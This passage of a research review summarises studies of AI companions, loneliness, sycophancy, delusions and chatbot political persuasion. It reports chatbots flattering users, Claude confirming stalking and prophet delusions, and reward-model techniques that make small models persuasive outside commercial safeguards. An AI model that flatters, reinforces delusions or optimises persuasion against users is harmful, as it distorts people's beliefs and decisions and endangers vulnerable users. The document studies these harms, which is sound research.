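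The trial measured how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship, but didn't follow them afterwards to see whether they did. Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute went beyond this measure when she summarised the trial by saying that people "actually sought more AI companionship" even as they enjoyed it less (Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*).

The study did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some of this was probably politeness, so Kirk and colleagues compared it with a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool, but they didn't randomise people between the two trials, and those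 who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be friendlier towards chatbots to begin with.

A month with a warm chatbot also led people to rate AI assistants in general as seeming more conscious (by 11 points) and as more likely to actually be conscious (by 4.9 points). A single session had no clear effect on the second rating. Most participants still thought AI is not conscious. But someone who suspects that a companion has feelings has more reason to feel guilty when it pleads with them to stay.

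### Mood and health after a month

Right after a conversation, people who used warm versions of the AI felt about 2.5 points more positive than those who used cool ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined; 0.00 SD) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined; 0.04 SD). The trial was large enough to rule out effects of much more than 0.1 SD.

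People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 48th percentile). They also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot, a much larger effect than warmth had.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the small difference in health as a missed opportunity rather than a harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. This again compares two separate trials, so it could reflect who signed up for each. The randomised results can't show whether a month with any chatbot is better than a month without one, because everyone in the longer trial had a chatbot. Warm and cool versions might have helped or harmed people equally.

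### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. According to the revised version of the paper, none of these conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the loneliness may have come first.

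Earlier accounts gave more weight to differences between the conditions. The report on ChatGPT use by Phang and colleagues links voice to better well-being after adjusting for how long people talked. This adjustment partly undoes the randomisation, because people chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them to voice or text. If voice led lonely people to talk for longer, comparing voice and text users who talked for the same time would compare different kinds of people. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that the links with heavy use, and with seeing the AI as a friend, are correlations.

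Phang and colleagues also compared 2,333 randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with 1,743 of its heaviest users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group did. Signs of emotional dependence were clearest at the extreme, such as among the top tenth of users.

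*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the OpenAI trial, arguing that a month of routine conversation shifted people's preferences for emotional support away from other people and towards AI, even though nobody had prompted the chatbot to provide such support. But every group in the trial used a chatbot, so something else could have caused the shift, such as repeated questions about getting support from AI.

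Longer studies have followed people who use chatbots by choice. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Fewer than half of participants answered all four surveys, according to figures in PsyPost's *turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*.

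*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with their characters had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with people in person accounted for much of the link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at once, so it can't show which changed first.

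### Trials that measured loneliness

Experiments with a comparison group give better evidence of benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) describes a week-long study in which participants talked to a companion for about 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. Loneliness was about a fifth lower afterwards, and people underestimated how much the conversations would help. Feeling heard seemed to matter more than how capable the chatbot was.

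Comparing people with their own earlier ratings can exaggerate a benefit, because they may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore also used a control group that didn't talk to the companion. Loneliness after the conversations was lower than in the control group on four of the seven days. It also fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because participants felt cared for when asked each day how they were feeling. In another of their experiments, the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to another person.

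In a 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-term students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal (UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)). Texting a student reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

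In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall difference in social health between the two groups. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a six-week study of a chatbot designed to support well-being, in which students who received it improved in emotional and general well-being compared with those who didn't. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, similarly rates the evidence as stronger for structured therapeutic chatbots than for companions.

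### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Another approach is to take chatbots away from people who already use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

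Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 SD more. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. They did not work noticeably longer hours. General well-being and mood did not change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the people who answered a further survey.

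Chatbots may therefore reduce human contact even when people don't use them for company, because asking someone for help is also a way of spending time together. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected to benefit from a break from AI may have tried harder to see people. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

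The trial also provides little evidence about emotional dependence. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depended on a chatbot would probably have refused.

### How the findings fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people right after a conversation, whereas the Canadian researchers looked for a change over two weeks. Chatbots may relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over time. Kirk and colleagues found that the same people were in better moods after conversations but got no lasting benefit from a warmer chatbot.

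The comparison group matters just as much, because the same companion can be better than YouTube, no better than a journal and worse than a fellow student. In De Freitas's experiment, the other person was a stranger in a short conversation, but the Canadian students had two weeks to get to know someone at their own university. The review of hyper attachment points out that the students had also met their partners briefly in person beforehand, which could have favoured the human partner. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and if it didn't, that could have favoured the human partner too.

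Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary chatbot use with almost none, which may explain why their results seem to contradict the studies that found no effect. In the OpenAI trial and the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, every group had a chatbot. If chatbots mainly affect loneliness by replacing conversations with people, comparing one chatbot with another could miss most of the effect.

Who takes part also matters. New students are surrounded by possible friends, so an evening with a chatbot may replace an evening with someone else. A housebound person living alone may have no such alternative. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. They were not assigned to use it often, so something other than the speaker may explain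 the result. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 190 people in total. Their combined result is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that chatbots help people with the fewest friends most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, but the study can't establish the cause.

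### When a companion changes or disappears

When a company alters a companion app, users' reactions can show how attached they had become. In February 2023, Replika stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play. People who had treated a character as a romantic partner found that it suddenly rejected them, and Samantha Cole of Vice reported that some were in crisis. The character still had the same name and face, but to many users it no longer seemed like the same person. Replika restored the old behaviour for existing users the following month. Later that year, a companion app called Soulmate shut down, and Business Insider reported that its users were grieving.

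Users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, reacted similarly to losing GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people complained. They probably missed, among other things, the warmth and validation that had worried OpenAI.

These reactions show that some people were strongly attached, but not how many. The survey by Phang and colleagues, conducted before the loss of GPT-4o, suggests that milder feelings are common. Both ordinary and heavy users said changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality would bother them, heavy users slightly more.

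Grief at losing a companion does not prove that it was harmful, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them. Companies still face a difficult choice, because keeping a flattering model available leaves users exposed to the flattery, while removing it suddenly hurts people who rely on it. A cold replacement may be particularly hard on them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 16% of people who said goodbye to the coolest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

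### Teenagers and people in crisis

None of the trials described here tested children, a serious gap given how common companion use is among teenagers. The review of hyper attachment cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning a 14-year-old to a chatbot designed to create attachment. They could more easily pay teenagers who already use companions to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults.

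People in crisis are also difficult to study because serious harm may be too rare for a trial to detect. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, each version of the chatbot had about 400 users. If a version seriously harmed one user in a thousand, there would be a two-in-three chance that it harmed none of the 400. The same rate among 100 million users would mean 100,000 people harmed. The researchers also gave participants a button for reporting harm and weekly support materials, which many products don't offer. The trial's finding of no average effect on health is therefore compatible with the rare cases behind the lawsuits over users' deaths.

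OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether talking to a chatbot makes these people safer, though it may for some. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024, 3% (about 30 people) said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These were self-reports with no comparison group, and the survey could not include anyone who had died by suicide.

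## What agreement and flattery do to users' judgement

Someone who hears only agreement has less reason to doubt themselves. A sycophantic chatbot may also leave out the arguments against a user's view. If agreement makes the chatbot seem trustworthy, the user may believe more of what it tells them and bring it their next problem.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a person has a hypothesis, *h*\*, and receives examples, *d*, that bear on it. An unbiased source draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic chatbot draws them from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true:

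unbiased source: *d* drawn from *p*(*d* | true process)

sycophantic chatbot: *d* drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*)

In an invented example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague resents her. If he does, 80% of his emails to her will be curt, and if he doesn't, 40% will be. Each curt email doubles the odds that he resents her, and each friendly one cuts them to a third. He doesn't resent her, so five typical emails would include two curt ones and three friendly ones, and her estimate would fall to 13%. A chatbot that picked emails to match her suspicion would show her four curt ones and one friendly one, and her estimate would rise to 84%. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but in the second she wrongly assumes the emails are typical.

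Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle, in which people try to work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. In Wason's original, people who see 2, 4, 6 often guess "even numbers going up by two" and test only sequences that fit that guess, so they never learn that any rising sequence fits the rule. In the new study, people who used an ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. Those who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule were five times as likely to discover it.

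Chandra and colleagues have modelled what happens when a chatbot repeatedly agrees with a user. As United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes it, the chatbot affirms a hunch, the user comes back with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The models show that this spiral is possible, but not how often it happens to real users.

### Advice about personal conflicts

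In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

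The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first two, about 1,600 people imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the chatbot took their side.

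| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. People also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. In the second experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI.

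The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The experiments also compared agreement only with disapproval, so much of the difference may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

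### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but a second model removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

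People who used the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not measurably more certain than those who used the neutral one. They were also no less humble about their own opinions, and no more likely to rate themselves above average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. But if people also heard agreement in these neutral replies, the comparison would understate the effect of agreement.

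People who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with others. Their preference for asking friends and family for personal advice, rather than the chatbot, also weakened. In another experiment, 592 people each had a single chatbot conversation about a personal problem. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort (by 0.18 SD) to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

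Ibrahim and colleagues think people judge their friends against a chatbot that makes them feel understood without any work. Their data fit this explanation, because satisfaction fell most where the chatbot came closest to matching other people in making users feel understood. But the drop was small, and satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate the views of one group, told it to challenge those of another, and gave it no instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026).

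*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to a validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while talking to a challenging one made their views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, so the main result applies to a chatbot told to take the user's side, not to the product as most people use it.

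The third experiment separated validation from information. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one. There was no such difference when the chatbots offered only approval or disagreement. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the model by Batista and Griffiths, in which the choice of evidence causes the harm. Users may also find this selective use of evidence hard to spot, because participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

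*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no significant effect of sycophancy on how often people changed their minds about topics such as a four-day working week. But the study split 200 people among four versions of a chatbot, and groups of about 50 are too small to detect changes of the size that Rathje and colleagues found. The version told to put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary one to reduce people's confidence in their opinions. It was also much less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying.

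### A chatbot that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 249 researchers whether AI advice would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. About 82% expected it to, but in the experiment it did the opposite.

Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was fairly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people with opposite leanings made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. The more sycophantic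 chatbot had a weaker effect, but people who talked to it ended up no further apart than those who decided alone.

A biased adviser can still be informative. More than a third of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and on questions with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. Users may also take flattery into account. The woman with the curt emails would be less alarmed if she knew her chatbot tended to pick them out. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less.

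These results are a good reason to doubt that ordinary assistants generally make people more extreme. They are less reassuring about a bitter argument with a sister, because few people care much about how to split $3, and a few minutes of advice can't show what months of it would do.

Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery either. In the same experiment, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, one agreeable, one stripped of validation and one that argued back, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. People may want roughly as much agreement as ordinary assistants already provide, which would give companies little reason to add more or remove any.

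### Warmth without agreement

People who feel attacked may stop listening, so a warm chatbot could be better at correcting them than a cold one. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gives some support to the first claim. Among its 336 participants, people with extreme views sometimes seemed to hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed, though this comes from reading the conversations rather than from a planned test. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who had first talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinions agreed more with the next person they talked to. They may have become more open-minded or just picked up the chatbot's way of talking.

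The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from agreement. Participants read an endorsement or a criticism in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. With either kind of reply, the style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement raised their belief in the chatbot's integrity by less when the style was warm. This suggests that criticism reduces trust less when it is delivered warmly, but the result only just reached statistical significance. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that flattery makes criticism easier to accept and found none.

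A chatbot can correct someone kindly, but training a model to be warm may make it correct people less often. The warm models that Kirk and colleagues used were also more sycophantic, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's models to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", meaning that it could distort a user's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

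| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. They usually arose because Claude validated what the user already believed, not because it made something up. Users generally asked for this help, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

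The researchers looked for actual harm as well as potential harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was one of the phrases that recurred.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations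 between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether this was because Claude changed, its users changed, or different kinds of users left ratings.

The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, and small errors matter when cases are so rare. If the models wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the severe rate for beliefs. The models probably also missed some severe cases, because each rating covered a single conversation and many people who regret taking advice never go back to say so.

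### Chatbots and delusions

Some of the severe conversations involved apparent delusions. In one group, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it told users that they really were prophets or gods. Many of these conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and the claims grew more elaborate over time. Claude reinforced these beliefs, but the conversations don't show whether users already held them.

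Reports of individual cases describe the most serious outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. Such accounts can show that a chatbot encouraged someone who was becoming ill, but not how common this is, because reporters and doctors notice these cases when they already suspect the chatbot.

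OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to their illness. In October 2025 the company put the figure at about 0.07% of weekly users, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so 800 million typical people would include more than two million with the illness. All 560,000 could have been ill whether or not they used ChatGPT, or the chatbot could have made many of them worse.

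Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a single patient. Mania often makes people sleep less and talk more, and chatbots are available at any hour, so long conversations may be an early symptom as well as a possible cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) discusses whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct condition, which is still an open question. To estimate how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions, researchers would need to compare the chat histories of people who became ill, from before their first symptoms, with those of similar people who stayed well.

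## How persuasive chatbots are when they argue

A sycophantic chatbot argues for whatever the user already thinks. In other experiments, researchers choose the position and instruct the chatbot to persuade the user of it.

### How the experiments work

People first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The software then randomly gives them either a chatbot that argues for the statement or no persuasive conversation at all. People in the second group, the control group, may chat with an AI about something non-political instead. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

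persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the control group moved 2 points without anyone arguing with them. Researchers also adjust for people's first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

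An effect of 9 points doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

### Training, instructions and tailoring

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its studies were smaller and may have missed a difference of this size.

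The British researchers then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for freely available models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (no clear effect) |
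| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. Chai had used the same best-of-*N* method to keep people talking.

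Training of this kind made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. With the reward model, the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

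Companies' ordinary training also affects how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from 100 times the computing power. Altman's criticism of sycophancy also covered a March version, but the experiments don't show whether flattery helped make the model persuasive.

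Tailoring arguments to the individual did little to make chatbots more persuasive, despite years of concern about political microtargeting. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the person's age, gender and party. No method of tailoring increased persuasion by more than one point.

Finally, they estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

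### Voters in three elections

Opinions about a well-known politician may be harder to change than opinions about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants said whom they preferred and why, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the conversations lasted about six minutes.

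Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, while Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

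The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's.

| Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 |
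| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so they overstate the effect one chatbot would have alone. Support for Harris, for example, rose by only 2.1 percentage points during a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. The figures also measure what people said they would do, and nobody checked how those people voted.

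The American effects were probably smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris. A further experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots there moved opinion by more than ten points on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had presumably thought about less. It also reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later, and that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

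### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with five groups of human persuaders. About 4,000 people in Britain took part in typed conversations about ten political issues, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and half had held at least roughly 10,000 such conversations.

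| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes only from the second experiment, in which the AI did slightly better. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

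The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed made far more difference, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly.

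This makes it hard to predict what would happen face to face. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and most people talk several times faster. The experiment also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The persuaders were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas someone might listen to a friend or a doctor for reasons that have little to do with how many arguments they make.

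In another experiment with 2,888 people, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

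Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

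### Campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with the kind of short video that campaigns use. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers measured the share of people who supported each position, so their figures refer to people changing sides.

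In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase moved 13.6% of people, and a video moved about 6%. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment.

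In that earlier experiment, some of the same researchers had found an older model no more persuasive than human campaign material. In the newer experiments, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least. In the second of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% of people and Grok 4 persuaded 11.8%.

The comparison is between one conversation and one video advertisement. In the first experiment, the typical participant read more than 600 words from the chatbot and wrote seven messages, which takes far longer than watching an advertisement. A campaign can also show an advertisement repeatedly to people who would never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Lisa Argyle's commentary on the two 2025 studies, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes AI as effectively "although not extraordinarily" persuasive. That description also seems fair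 for the later results.

### Why facts seem to work

Some chatbots persuade more than others, and the best available explanation is that they make more factual claims. In the British study of 707 issues, chatbots were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when given any of seven alternative instructions. The alternatives included telling stories, appealing to people's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about someone's experiences and listens without judging. Each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

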